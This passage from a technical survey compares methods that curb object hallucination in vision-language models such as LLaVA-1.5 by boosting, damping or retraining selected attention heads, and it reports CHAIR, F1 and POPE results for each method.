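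On 500 COCO images with greedy decoding, PAI lowered CHAIR_S from 46.6 to 24.8 percent in LLaVA-1.5, from 51.2 to 37.6 percent in Shikra and from 32.8 to 26.3 percent in MiniGPT-4. Other groups have rerun PAI on LLaVA-1.5 and found drops of different sizes. Jiang, Chen and colleagues measured a drop from 53.0 to 24.2 percent. In *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*, Jo, Bae and Kim (2026) measured a drop from 56.2 to 25.6 percent. Zohrabi and colleagues measured a smaller drop with greedy decoding, from 51.6 to 34.5 percent.

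Small differences in the setup could explain this spread, because the result depends heavily on α. Liu, Zheng and Chen tested several values in LLaVA-1.5, keeping γ at 1.1:

| α | CHAIR_S (%) | CHAIR_I (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No PAI | 46.2 | 13.8 | 75.9 |
| 0.2 | 47.4 | 13.6 | 76.9 |
| 0.4 | 42.4 | 12.4 | 76.9 |
| 0.5 | 24.6 | 6.8 | 74.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 62.6 |

PAI has little effect at settings up to 0.4. At 0.6, hardly any captions contain a false object, but F1 falls by 13 points, so the captions must leave out many real objects. The researchers stopped the test at 0.7 because the model's answers had become unbalanced. The useful range is narrow and differs between models.

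The benefit also seems limited to longer answers. When Jo and colleagues tested PAI on POPE's yes-or-no questions, LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy rose only from 84.8 to 84.9 percent.

### Strengthening regions on which heads agree

*PAINT* (2025) objects that PAI boosts all image tokens by the same factor, however informative they are, and so can amplify noise. Comparing heads is one way to choose which image tokens to boost. Jiang, Chen and colleagues looked at the attention maps of individual heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The heads attended to the bus when the model wrote "bus" for a real bus, but to several different objects when it hallucinated "people".

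Their method, heads-guided attention intervention, therefore raises an image token's score according to all heads in the layer:

new score in head h = s(h) + α × average of |s| over all heads

Every head gets the same increase for a given image token. With α = 0.5, a token with scores of 3 and 2 in two heads gains 1.25 in both, and a token with scores of 1 and 0 gains 0.25. The researchers changed layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same layers as in their detector. CHAIR_S fell from 53.0 to 25.0 percent, while F1 hardly changed (76.7 to 76.1). In Shikra, CHAIR_S fell from 57.6 to 23.8 percent and F1 from 75.3 to 72.7.

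To test whether combining heads helps, Jiang, Chen and colleagues applied PAI's attention rule to the same layers, without the subtraction. CHAIR_S was 26.6 percent in LLaVA-1.5-7B, almost as low as with their own rule, but 45.8 percent in Shikra, much higher than with their own rule.

The average is also an imperfect measure of agreement. Scores of 4 and 0 have the same average as scores of 2 and 2, although only the second pair agrees. AFIP, a method that Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, adds a penalty for disagreement:

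new score in head h = s(h) + average of |s| − α × variance of |s|

In each layer, the method computes the average and variance over the heads that respond most strongly to the image. If both heads in the example are among them and α is 0.1, the token with scores of 4 and 0 gains 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.6, and the token with scores of 2 and 2 gains 2 because its variance is 0.

AFIP also counteracts the decline in image attention as a caption gets longer. For each head, it finds which of the last eight generated tokens the head attends to most, and adds a fraction of the head's image scores from that token's step to its current image scores. A gate turns off all changes in a head whose highest text score exceeds its highest image score by more than a threshold, so that the model can still finish sentences and end the caption normally.

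Li, Liu and colleagues changed every layer from layer 5 up. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR_S fell from 55.4 to 16.8 percent, compared with 24.6 percent for heads-guided intervention in the same experiment. In Qwen-VL, it fell from 28.2 to 16.6 percent. CHAIR_S in LLaVA-1.5-7B was 49.6 percent without the adjustment based on several heads, 22.6 percent without the gate and 19.3 percent without the past image scores.

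AFIP's better results more likely come from its choice of layers than from its penalty for disagreement. Changing the penalty's strength made little difference. When AFIP was limited to layers 5 to 18, it scored 23.7 percent, close to the 24.6 percent of heads-guided intervention, which uses the same layers.

The results call for caution. The paper reports the precision of the captions but not F1, so a reader can't tell how many real objects they leave out, and a low CHAIR_S can be misleading, as it is for PAI at α = 0.6. AFIP's CHAIR_S in LLaVA-1.5-7B also fell from 21.6 percent with a limit of 128 tokens to 15.0 percent with a limit of 256. With greedy decoding, a higher limit can only add text to a caption, so this drop must come from different images or settings.

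### Reinforcing heads that respond to the image

Instead of changing where heads attend, a method can amplify the heads that already use the image. He, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking the Code of Hallucination in LVLMs with Vision-aware Head Divergence*, find these heads by removing the image and measuring how far each head's output moves:

VHD = distance between the head's output with the image and its output without it

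Vision-aware head divergence (VHD) is the distance between a head's output with the image and its output without it. If these outputs are (0.3, 0.5) and (0, 0.1), the head's VHD is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Unlike an attention weight, VHD depends on the value vectors. In LLaVA-1.5, a few heads had a much higher VHD than the rest. The sum of the highest VHDs in each layer was generally lower when the model wrote a hallucinated word than when it wrote a correct one.

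The method for reducing hallucination works as follows:

1. When the model generates the first token of the caption, compute the VHD of every head in the chosen layers.
2. Set the value to zero for heads with an unusually high VHD whose output is also unusually large without the image. Their high VHD comes from a surge when the image is missing.
3. In each layer, select the half of the heads with the highest values.
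4. Double the outputs of these heads for the whole caption.

Doubling a head's output leaves its attention weights unchanged and also doubles whatever the head took from the text. In the LLaVA models, the researchers changed the second layer and the last 14 layers. Averaged over five samples of 500 images, CHAIR_S fell from 49.7 to 33.3 percent in LLaVA-1.5-7B, while the average caption length fell only from 83 to 81 words. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which had fewer hallucinations to begin with, CHAIR_S fell from 29.1 to 25.0 percent.

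The method selects heads anew for every image, which turned out to be important. When He, Zhu and colleagues selected heads on one image and used them for all others, CHAIR_S was 44.7 percent in LLaVA-1.5-7B. In LLaVA-NeXT it was 37.0 percent, well above the level without any intervention. Heads selected by their average over many images might do better, though, since a single image is a poor basis for a fixed set.

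Jo and colleagues also compare head outputs with and without the image, but they use the difference itself. In each layer, they calculate a head's output twice, once normally and once with the image tokens masked for the current position. They then add a multiple of the difference:

new output = with image + γ × (with image − without image)

This is closely related to raising attention. If m is the head's image share, its normal output is m times the average image value vector plus (1 − m) times the text-only output. Substituting this into the formula gives the output the head would produce with an image share of (1 + γ) × m. With γ = 2.4, the value for LLaVA-1.5, a head with an image share of 10 percent would act as if its share were 34 percent.

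Jo and colleagues also remove the part of the difference that is parallel to the text-only output. For example, if the outputs are (2, 1) with the image and (1, 0) without it, the difference is (1, 1), and only (0, 1) remains. This adds image information to the head's output without removing the information from the text. With a limit of 128 tokens, CHAIR_S in LLaVA-1.5 fell from 56.2 to 21.0 percent and F1 rose from 70.6 to 74.4.

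*Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* proposes VisFlow, which strengthens attention to informative image tokens and weakens some heads' attention to the system prompt and nearby text.

### Two results that don't fit

Yang and colleagues tested whether too little attention to the image causes hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B. If it does, raising that attention should help most in the heads that contribute most to hallucination. They multiplied these hallucination heads' image attention by factors of up to 3.5, but CHAIR_I did not improve. It also did not improve when they changed random heads instead. Lowering the hallucination heads' attention to text reduced CHAIR_I.

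If the weights are rescaled to sum to one after the change, a factor of 3.5 raises the image's share of these heads' attention to image and text from 17 to 42 percent. That is about the same as in the heads that favor grounded words, so the null result means that a low image share can't be the only thing that makes these heads harmful.

Yang and colleagues think that text token vectors contain directions that no combination of image tokens can reproduce. If so, adding more image information would leave much of the misleading text information in place.

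*AdaIAT* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) aims to avoid the repetitive captions that PAI can produce, a problem that *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) also describes. It applies PAI's attention rule to the caption tokens that the model has already written, instead of to the image tokens. This reduced hallucination, although it should have increased it if reliance on earlier text were the cause.

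Their full method, AdaIAT, works after the softmax. It multiplies each head's attention to the earlier caption by

1 + α × M

and rescales all the weights to sum to one. M is the head's average attention per caption token when the model writes real objects, divided by the same average for hallucinated ones. The change applies only in layers where attention to the caption has fallen below a threshold. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, α is 6. If M is 1.5, the factor is 10, so a head with 10 percent of its attention on the caption and 30 percent on the image ends up with 53 percent on the caption and 16 percent on the image. The image share is nearly halved.

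Zhong and colleagues compared the methods on 500 COCO images, with the best settings they found for each. The table gives CHAIR_S in percent:

| Model | No change | PAI | Heads-guided intervention | AdaIAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.0 | 31.8 | 31.4 | 31.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 47.8 | 34.2 | 26.4 | 25.2 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 25.8 | 20.4 | 21.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.6 | 32.0 | 30.4 | 28.4 |

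In LLaVA-1.5-7B, raising attention to the caption works as well as raising attention to the image. AdaIAT also has a slightly higher F1 than the unchanged model (79.4 vs. 77.9), so it doesn't simply name fewer objects. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the newest of these models, PAI's improvement of 1.6 points is well within sampling error for 500 images, and even AdaIAT's gain is modest.

The observation behind AdaIAT is less convincing than its results. Zhong and colleagues found that real object words gave each earlier caption token 1.5 to 2.5 times as much attention as hallucinated words did. But hallucinated words tend to come later, when more caption tokens share the attention. For example, a word that puts 20 percent of its attention on 20 caption tokens gives each 1 percent, while a later word that puts 40 percent on 80 tokens gives each 0.5 percent, although the total has doubled. This also explains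 why Hoang-Xuan and colleagues, who measured total attention to the caption, found more of it for hallucinated words.

### What could reconcile the results

Subtracting a text-only prediction contributes little to PAI's success in LLaVA-1.5. With α at 0.2, PAI had no benefit even though it still included the subtraction. Liu, Zheng and Chen also raised γ from 1.1 to 2.0, which strengthens the subtraction tenfold, but CHAIR_S fell only from 24.6 to 24.2 percent. Jiang, Chen and colleagues got most of the improvement without any subtraction. The subtraction mattered more in MiniGPT-4, where the attention rule alone lowered CHAIR_S only from 31.8 to 30.2 percent, while full PAI lowered it to 23.2 percent.

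The choice of heads is a better explanation. PAI and heads-guided intervention change every head in many layers, whereas Yang and colleagues changed a small group. If many heads carry the same information about the image, strengthening a few may have no noticeable effect. This would also explain why changing random heads made no difference, and why Wang and colleagues gained little from changing four.

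The choice of layers may also matter, since hallucination heads lie mostly in the middle and late layers. When Jiang, Chen and colleagues applied their rule only to layers 19 to 26 or 27 to 31 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR_S stayed at about 53 percent, the same as without any change. By those layers, the object word's vector may already contain what the model will take from the image. But changing late layers can still help. When Li, Liu and colleagues applied AFIP only to layers 18 to 32, CHAIR_S fell from 55.4 to 36.7 percent. The results may differ because AFIP uses a different rule and also brings in past image scores.

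The methods also differ in strength. PAI adds to the scores before the softmax, which multiplies a token's weight by e^(α|s|) before normalization. With α = 0.5, any image token whose score is more than 2.5 away from zero gets a larger boost than 3.5, the largest factor Yang and colleagues tried. Since PAI has little effect until α reaches about 0.5, Yang and colleagues' factors may have been too small. They also multiplied the weights of all image tokens in a head by the same factor, so a head that was attending to an attention sink or the wrong object continued to do so. Rules that act before the softmax can instead change how attention is distributed within the image.

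AdaIAT scales attention after the softmax and works, so scaling there isn't a problem in itself. A fair comparison between changing attention before the softmax and changing it after would use the same heads in both cases, with strengths chosen so that the image's share of attention rises equally.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that raising attention to the caption helps because caption tokens carry image information in a more usable form. Unlike the vectors of image tokens, those of caption tokens are computed after the model has combined the image with the user's request. Sammani and Deligiannis's image-removal experiments support the idea that text positions can store visual information. On this view, PAI strengthens information from the image directly, and AdaIAT strengthens it through the text.

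*Modality Bias in LVLMs* (2025) reports that some hallucinations occur when the model focuses too much on text and others when it focuses too much on the image, and its method adjusts the model's focus on both. If so, raising attention to the image everywhere would correct some errors but could add others.

Recomputing the vectors of the caption tokens without the image, then reapplying AdaIAT, would directly test Zhong and colleagues' explanation. If AdaIAT's benefit disappears, the caption tokens must have been supplying visual information. If the benefit remains, attention to the caption helps for another reason, perhaps because it keeps the model's output consistent with the scene it has already described.

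## Switching off or damping selected heads during generation

Another way to reduce hallucination is to weaken the heads that make false words more likely. A head's output consists of a part that comes from image tokens and a part that comes from text tokens. Most of these methods multiply the two parts by different factors:

new output = a × image part + b × text part

Setting a = b = 0 switches a head off. With a = 1 and b = 0, the head passes on only information from the image. Researchers must also decide whether to change the same heads throughout generation or select them again for every token, and whether to change them at every step or only under a certain condition.

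### A fixed set of heads that attend too much to text

Yang and colleagues first multiplied the text attention of a fixed set of heads, the hallucination heads they had found by ablation in LLaVA-1.5-7B, by constant factors between 1 and 0. This lowered CHAIR_I, while the same change to random heads had no comparable effect. They don't report whether the random heads came from the same layers. Setting the text weights to zero at every step also made the captions worse. Their BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with human-written captions, fell by up to about one point from roughly 18.

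AD-HH, short for adaptive deactivation of hallucination heads, therefore makes the change conditional:

1. Before any captioning, select the 20 heads with the highest contrastive scores.
2. At each step, add up the attention weights that each of these heads puts on text tokens.
3. If a head's sum exceeds 0.4, set its text weights to zero for that step. Otherwise, leave the head alone.
4. Compute the head's output from the resulting weights.

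Suppose one of the 20 heads puts 0.20 of its attention on the system prompt, 0.15 on the image, 0.05 on the instruction and 0.60 on the caption so far. If the system prompt doesn't count as text, as in the researchers' earlier measurements, the head's text attention is 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65, which exceeds the threshold. Suppose also that the average value vector is (1, 0) for the image tokens, (0, 1) for the text tokens and (0, 0) for the system prompt. Removing the text contribution then changes the head's output from (0.15, 0.65) to (0.15, 0). If its text attention drops to 0.35 at the next step, the head works normally again.

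The published algorithm doesn't rescale the remaining weights, so the total attention weight on the image stays at 0.15. AD-HH therefore removes information from the text without adding any from the image. This fits the earlier result that raising image attention in the same heads didn't help. The threshold probably also concentrates the changes late in the caption, where text gets more of the attention and false objects are more common.

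On 500 COCO images with a limit of 128 tokens, AD-HH lowered CHAIR_S from 51.8 to 29.6 percent in LLaVA-1.5-7B. In MiniGPT-4, where Yang and colleagues used ten heads and a threshold of 0.5, it fell only from 40.6 to 35.2 percent. Larger models also improved less than LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Model | CHAIR_S before (%) | CHAIR_S after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 28.4 | 22.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 48.6 | 38.8 |
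| Chameleon-30B | 38.0 | 34.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 23.2 | 20.4 |

The condition helped preserve quality. For the same number of heads, AD-HH gave a better balance between CHAIR_I and BLEU than zeroing the text weights at every step, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's BLEU score hardly changed (17.9 to 17.8). Three student raters scored 500 captions per method from 1 to 5. Their average for avoiding hallucinations rose from 3.25 to 3.87, while the average for fluency and descriptive detail fell from 3.99 to 3.85. Switching off more heads reduced hallucination further but eventually lowered BLEU, so using 20 heads is a compromise.

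Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, keep the fixed set and the threshold but also increase attention to the image. They select the 20 heads whose removal most lowers the probability of hallucinated words and, by their description, don't subtract the effect on grounded words. When a selected head's text attention exceeds 0.3, they multiply its text weights by 0.1 and its image weights by 3.5. In the example, the head's image attention would rise from 0.15 to about 0.53, and its text attention would fall from 0.65 to about 0.07.

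Their method, AIR, also evens out the attention by moving each weight 30 percent of the way towards the average weight. This is meant to stop single text tokens, such as a line break, from dominating. In LLaVA-1.5, with a limit of 256 tokens, the two changes had very different effects:

| Change | CHAIR_S (%) | CHAIR_I (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 13.7 | 83 |
| Evening out only | 48.6 | 12.1 | 84 |
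| Shifting attention from text to image only | 32.1 | 9.9 | 85 |
| Both | 28.8 | 8.6 | 86 |

Most of the benefit comes from shifting attention from text to image. The table doesn't separate the effect of reducing text attention from that of increasing image attention, so the factor of 3.5 may contribute little.

### Silencing some heads and doubling others

Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Intervene-All-Paths*, also use fixed sets, but they change them at every step and score heads in two ways. The first score measures how a head affects the next word directly. They apply the logit lens to the vector that enters a layer, then do so again after adding only that head's output, and record how much the log-probability of the word rises. The text score is

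text score = average rise for grounded words − average rise for hallucinated words

If a head raises the log-probability of grounded words by 0.02 on average and that of hallucinated words by 0.10, it scores −0.08. This score makes the same comparison as the contrastive score, with the opposite sign, but it takes one run of the model for all heads instead of one run per head. It misses any effect a head has through later layers.

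The second score uses attention at the first mention of each object:

image score = average attention to the object's region, for real objects − average attention to the whole image, for absent objects

A head scores 0.20 if it puts 30 percent of its attention on the correct region when an object is present and 10 percent on the image when the object is absent.

For captions, Qian and colleagues' method, AllPath, switches off the 40 heads with the lowest text scores. It doubles the output of the 40 heads with the highest text scores and the 50 with the highest image scores. This changes up to 130 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 heads. For short answers, the method selects heads separately and uses smaller groups of 20, 20 and 10. AllPath lowered CHAIR_S from 52.2 to 26.6 percent and CHAIR_I from 14.6 to 7.2 percent. The paper doesn't report recall or caption length with these results, so the captions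 may also name fewer real objects.

On yes-or-no questions, most of the improvement seems to come from doubling heads. The full method raised accuracy on POPE's random split from 85.1 to 87.2 percent. When Qian and colleagues multiplied the harmful heads by 0.8 instead of 0, which damps them only slightly, accuracy was 86.8 percent. On the adversarial split, accuracy was 80.9 percent for the unchanged model, 82.0 with slight damping and 82.8 with the harmful heads switched off. They didn't repeat this test on captions, where switching heads off may matter more.

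### Silencing heads only after a false premise

AD-HH decides separately for each head and each token. MACI, the method of Jiang and colleagues, makes one decision per question. It is meant for prompts with a false premise and has two parts:

- **Detection.** The method averages the output vectors of 40 resisting heads at the last token of the prompt. A logistic regression trained on labeled questions turns this average into the probability that the prompt conflicts with the image.
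- **Intervention.** If the probability reaches a threshold, the method sets the outputs of the driving heads to zero.

Jiang and colleagues used the resisting heads for detection because the intervention doesn't change them, which keeps the two steps separate. The driving heads worked about as well for detection. For false premises about objects, the detector's AUROC was 0.89 to 0.95 in the five models. For false premises about attributes such as color, which weren't in its training data, AUROC was 0.77 to 0.89.

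The table shows how often answers followed a false premise, and how accurate the models were on matching questions without one:

| Model | False answers before (%) | False answers after (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8 | 24.1 | 78.2 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5 | 26.4 | 74.7 | 74.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4 | 26.2 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0 | 46.8 | 73.5 | 68.8 |
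| LLaVA-7B | 86.4 | 67.6 | 63.4 | 56.9 |

MACI keeps most of the benefit of silencing the driving heads on every question, which lowered the rate of false answers by at most four points more than MACI did. MACI intervenes on a neutral question only when its detector flags the question by mistake, so these false alarms must cause the loss of accuracy on neutral questions. The paper doesn't report accuracy on neutral questions with the heads always off, so it is unclear how much accuracy the detector preserves.

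The accuracy figures also depend on which language model judged the answers. The figures in the table come from DeepSeek-V3.2. When Llama-3.3-70B judged the same answers, LLaVA's accuracy fell by 1.5 points instead of 6.5, and Qwen3-VL's fell by 2.2 points instead of 0.1. The two judges agreed more closely on the main result, the drop in false answers. With Llama as the judge, false answers fell from 85.1 to 63.5 percent in LLaVA and from 27.5 to 24.0 percent in Qwen3-VL.

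### Choosing the heads again for every token

A method can also rank heads by their current attention to the image and damp the lowest ones. *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (2025) tested this ranking in LLaVA by suppressing 15 percent of the heads in each layer. Suppressing the heads with the most image attention roughly doubled the hallucination rate. The rate fell considerably when the heads with the least image attention were suppressed, but the captions became shorter and F1 dropped.

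Sarkar, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Image-Guided Head Suppression*, use a similar ranking in their method, SPIN, with a much smaller share of heads in some models. For each new token, SPIN adds up every head's scores for the image tokens and keeps the k heads with the highest sums in each layer. It multiplies the outputs of the others by a small factor α:

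factor = 1 if the head is among the top k in its layer, otherwise α

This damps the image part and the text part equally. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the researchers suppress 5 percent of the heads, which is one or two of the 32 in each layer. They choose the share of heads, the layers and α separately for each model. On 500 COCO images with greedy decoding, SPIN gave these results:

| Model | Heads suppressed (%) | Layers | α | CHAIR_S before → after (%) | F1 before → after (%) |
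|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5 | 1–32 | 0.08 | 44.4 → 26.4 | 77.8 → 77.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 10 | 1–20 | 0 | 41.4 → 29.2 | 78.9 → 79.1 |
| Shikra | 40 | 1–32 | 0 | 55.2 → 30.6 | 75.4 → 75.4 |
| Qwen-VL | 30 | 1–20 | 0.08 | 46.2 → 29.6 | 76.5 → 78.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 20 | 1–16 | 0.05 | 35.6 → 26.8 | 71.7 → 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2 | 1–16 | 0.05 | 34.8 → 30.6 | 75.7 → 74.7 |

F1 stays almost the same in most models, so SPIN doesn't simply make them name fewer objects. GPT-4o rated LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions as more accurate with SPIN (7.19 against 6.50 out of 10) but less detailed (6.12 against 6.83). Lowering α from 0.08 to 0.01 reduced this model's CHAIR_S to 16.6 percent, but F1 also dropped, to 74.6.

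The results don't establish that SPIN works by removing heads that neglect the image. As written, its formula ranks heads by their raw scores, before the softmax. Suppose head A gives every image token a score of −1 and every text token −3, while head B gives them 1 and 3. Head A favors image tokens and head B favors text, but head A's image scores have the lower sum, so SPIN would suppress head A first. With the selected heads fully off, ranking heads by their scores for all tokens, including text, worked almost as well as ranking them by image tokens alone (a CHAIR_S of 17.6 percent against 17.4). Image tokens made up most of the input, which could explain the similar results.

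The gain in LLaVA-1.5-7B also depends almost entirely on changing the first three layers. When Sarkar and colleagues left those layers unchanged, CHAIR_S was 42.0 percent, close to the unmodified model's 44.4 percent. The hallucination heads lie in the middle and late layers, so SPIN and AD-HH must work largely through different heads.

The share of heads suppressed can affect hallucination unpredictably. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, fully suppressing 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent of the heads in layers 1 to 32 gave CHAIR_S scores of 45.8, 29.6, 41.6 and 36.0 percent, respectively. These differences are too large to be sampling error, so a setting that works for one model may not work for another.

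MiniGPT-4 began to repeat itself under SPIN, and its average caption length rose from 84 to as much as 321. Sarkar and colleagues added a repetition penalty, which makes recently used tokens less likely. With a penalty of 1.1, CHAIR_S was 17.6 percent, compared with 31.4 percent without SPIN, but the average length was only 45. The shorter captions must explain part of this improvement, but they can't explain all of it, because a weaker penalty and a different choice of heads gave a CHAIR_S of 19.2 percent with an average length of 100.

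SPIN was less reliable with random sampling than with greedy decoding. In MiniGPT-4, CHAIR_S still fell from 31.8 to 23.6 percent, but CHAIR_I rose from 11.8 to 12.5 percent and F1 fell from 66.4 to 62.9.

### Damping text where it conflicts with the image

Switching off a whole head also discards the information it took from the image. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) damps only the text part of a head, as AD-HH does, and leaves the image part alone. But its method selects heads again for every token, based on the estimated effect of each part on that token.

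The effect of the image part or text part of a head's output is how much the word's log-probability would fall if that part were removed. Removing every part of every head one at a time would take far too long, so the researchers estimate all the effects from one run of the model and one gradient calculation. The gradient measures how the log-probability responds to a small change in a head's output, and its dot product with either part estimates that part's effect.

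The method, CRG, acts only on heads whose two parts have opposite effects. If the image part supports the word and the text part opposes it, CRG damps the text part mildly, by a factor between 0.5 and 1. If the text part supports the word and the image part opposes it, the factor is between 0 and 0.5, because this is the pattern that Cheng and colleagues associate with hallucination. Within each group, it selects the heads with the lowest visual reliance:

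visual reliance = |image effect| / (|image effect| + |text effect|)

Suppose the model is about to write "bench". In one head, the image part changes the word's log-probability by −0.2 and the text part changes it by +0.6, so the head's visual reliance is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If CRG multiplies the text part by 0.1, the text's estimated contribution falls from +0.6 to +0.06, and the head's total contribution changes from +0.4 to −0.14, so the head now makes "bench" less likely.

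With a limit of 512 tokens, CRG lowered CHAIR_S from 52.8 to 34.2 percent in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 50.2 to 32.4 percent in Qwen-VL-Chat. Captions became slightly longer, and recall rose from 77.3 to 77.8 percent in LLaVA and from 76.4 to 81.6 percent in Qwen-VL-Chat. Writing shorter captions or mentioning fewer real objects therefore cannot explain the reduction, so this is some of the clearest evidence that damping text reduces hallucination.

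It is less clear that the type of conflict matters. In LLaVA, CHAIR_S was 34.7 percent when CRG acted only where text supported the word against the image, and 35.2 percent when it acted only where the image supported the word against the text. Acting only in the latter case should make the current word more likely, so it can't reduce hallucination by blocking that word. It may strengthen correct words, or damping text in almost any head may help. Damping the text part of random heads in the same layers would test the second possibility.

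CRG also can't correct an error that both parts support. This could happen when the image tokens encode the false object, as in the earlier example of apples and oranges at a fruit stand.

### Results under the same protocol

Four of these papers compared their method with PAI or AD-HH in captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B. Each row of the table comes from one experiment, so only figures in the same row are comparable. All figures are CHAIR_S in percent:

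| Experiment | No change | PAI | AD-HH | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues | 44.4 | 27.2 | – | 26.4 (SPIN) |
| Sun, Li and colleagues | 51.8 | – | 35.2 | 28.8 (AIR) |
| Qian and colleagues | 52.2 | 28.8 | 33.2 | 26.6 (AllPath) |
| Cheng and colleagues | 52.8 | 39.1 | – | 34.2 (CRG) |

Each new method has the lowest hallucination score in its own experiment, but its developers chose its settings. SPIN's advantage over PAI is well within sampling error for 500 captions. AD-HH reduced hallucination in both independent tests, though by less than in its original paper. It also did worse than PAI in the one experiment that included both, so weakening a few selected heads isn't clearly better than strengthening attention to the image in all heads.

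Results conflict on how AD-HH affects other tasks. Yang and colleagues found that it raised LLaVA's score on MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions about images, from 31.4 to 34.3. In tests by Sun, Li and colleagues, AD-HH lowered the score from 27.6 to 23.5, while AIR raised it to 32.0.

Qian and colleagues also found that AD-HH had no effect on POPE's yes-or-no questions. They suggest the model uses the image differently for such questions. When they blocked attention from the answer tokens to the image, POPE accuracy fell by less than two points, whereas CHAIR_I in captions rose from 14.6 to 32.4 percent. For a yes-or-no question, most of the visual information apparently reaches the answer through the question tokens. Changing heads while the model answers can still help, since CRG raised LLaVA's average POPE accuracy from 81.4 to 87.7 percent. AD-HH may fail on these questions because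 its heads, which Yang and colleagues selected using captions, matter little for them.

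## Retraining only the selected heads

AD-HH must check the attention weights of its 20 heads at every step of every caption. It therefore doesn't work with fast attention software such as FlashAttention, which saves memory by never storing these weights. For this reason, Yang and colleagues also tried retraining the heads, which removes the need for checks during captioning. They had found that the attention maps of the top hallucination heads changed slowly during LLaVA's original training on image instructions, which suggested that these heads needed their own training signal.

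### A penalty on text attention

Their method, targeted fine-tuning of hallucination heads (TF-HH), adds a penalty to the usual training loss. For each token of a training answer, the loss is

loss = −log P(correct token) + λ × sum of log A(h) over the selected heads h

where A(h) is the total attention that head h puts on text tokens and λ is 2. The first term keeps the model writing normally, and the second rewards the heads for attending less to text. Because of the logarithm, halving a head's text attention always lowers the loss by 2 × log 2 = 1.39, whether it falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.2 to 0.1. Only the first term stops the heads from ignoring text altogether.

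Yang and colleagues trained the query and key matrices of the top 30 hallucination heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, along with the final layer that converts vectors into word scores. They trained for 200 steps of 128 examples each on LLaVA's instruction data, using less than 3 percent of the computation of the original instruction training. When they also trained the value matrices, the hallucination rate (apparently CHAIR_I) was 20.9 percent, worse than the original model's 13.3 percent. They suspect this is because training the value matrices disrupts the value vectors themselves, while training the queries and keys only changes how a head mixes them.

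The choice of heads made a large difference:

| Part trained | CHAIR_S (%) | CHAIR_I (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 13.3 |
| All parameters | 56.3 | 15.6 |
| 30 random heads | 54.4 | 15.7 |
| 30 hallucination heads | 35.0 | 8.7 |

The comparison with random heads makes it unlikely that extra training alone explains the improvement, although the paper doesn't say whether those heads came from the same layers. AD-HH did better in this model, with a CHAIR_S of 29.6 percent, but TF-HH did better in MiniGPT-4 (32.0 percent, against 35.2 for AD-HH). Retraining also seems to harm text quality less. LLaVA's BLEU score rose from 17.9 to 18.8, and the raters' average for fluency and detail barely changed (3.99 before and 4.01 after).

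### From diagnosis to adapter

Sandhu and colleagues also selected and retrained heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but with a different training signal and a layer-matched control. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Caption 200 COCO images and record the image attention of all 1,024 heads at every object word. Rank the heads by how much lower this attention is for hallucinated words than for grounded ones.
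2. Ablate heads one at a time, including some from outside the top of the ranking, and measure the change in the log-probability of hallucinated words. Keep the 32 heads with the largest effect, which lie in 19 layers.
3. Train a small adapter that changes only these heads.
4. During captioning, penalize object words whenever the 32 heads attend too little to the image.

The head selection has two weaknesses. The ranking doesn't control for a word's position, so a head may rank highly only because its image attention falls as the caption grows. The ablation step, as described, also doesn't subtract a head's effect on grounded words, so some of the 32 heads may support object words in general, not just hallucinated ones. AD-HH worked much less well when Yang and colleagues left out that subtraction.

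Sandhu and colleagues adapted the query, key and value matrices of the selected heads with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. One head's query matrix has 4,096 × 128 = 524,288 entries, while an adapter of rank 8, the rank used here, has only 8 × (4,096 + 128) = 33,792.

They trained the adapter with a form of direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of answers. The preferred answer was a COCO caption written by a person, and the rejected answer was the model's own caption with a hallucinated object. The loss falls as the model favors the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than it did before training.

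The penalty in the last step depends on g, the average share of attention that the 32 heads put on the image. If g is below 0.08, the score of every object word changes by

10 × (g − 0.08)

At g = 0.05, the change is −0.3, which multiplies the odds of an object word against any non-object word by e^(−0.3) = 0.74. The penalty is mild, since the factor is still 0.45 at g = 0. It also applies equally to all object words, so it can make the model name fewer objects but can't make a cup that is in the image more likely relative to a bench that isn't. The full method needs attention weights at every step, so it loses the main practical advantage of retraining.

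On 400 new COCO images, the results were:

| Method | CHAIR_S (%) | CHAIR_I (%) | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.0 | 15.6 | 61.1 |
| Adapter only | 26.5 | 10.4 | 27.6 |
| Penalty only | 31.0 | 14.1 | 62.1 |
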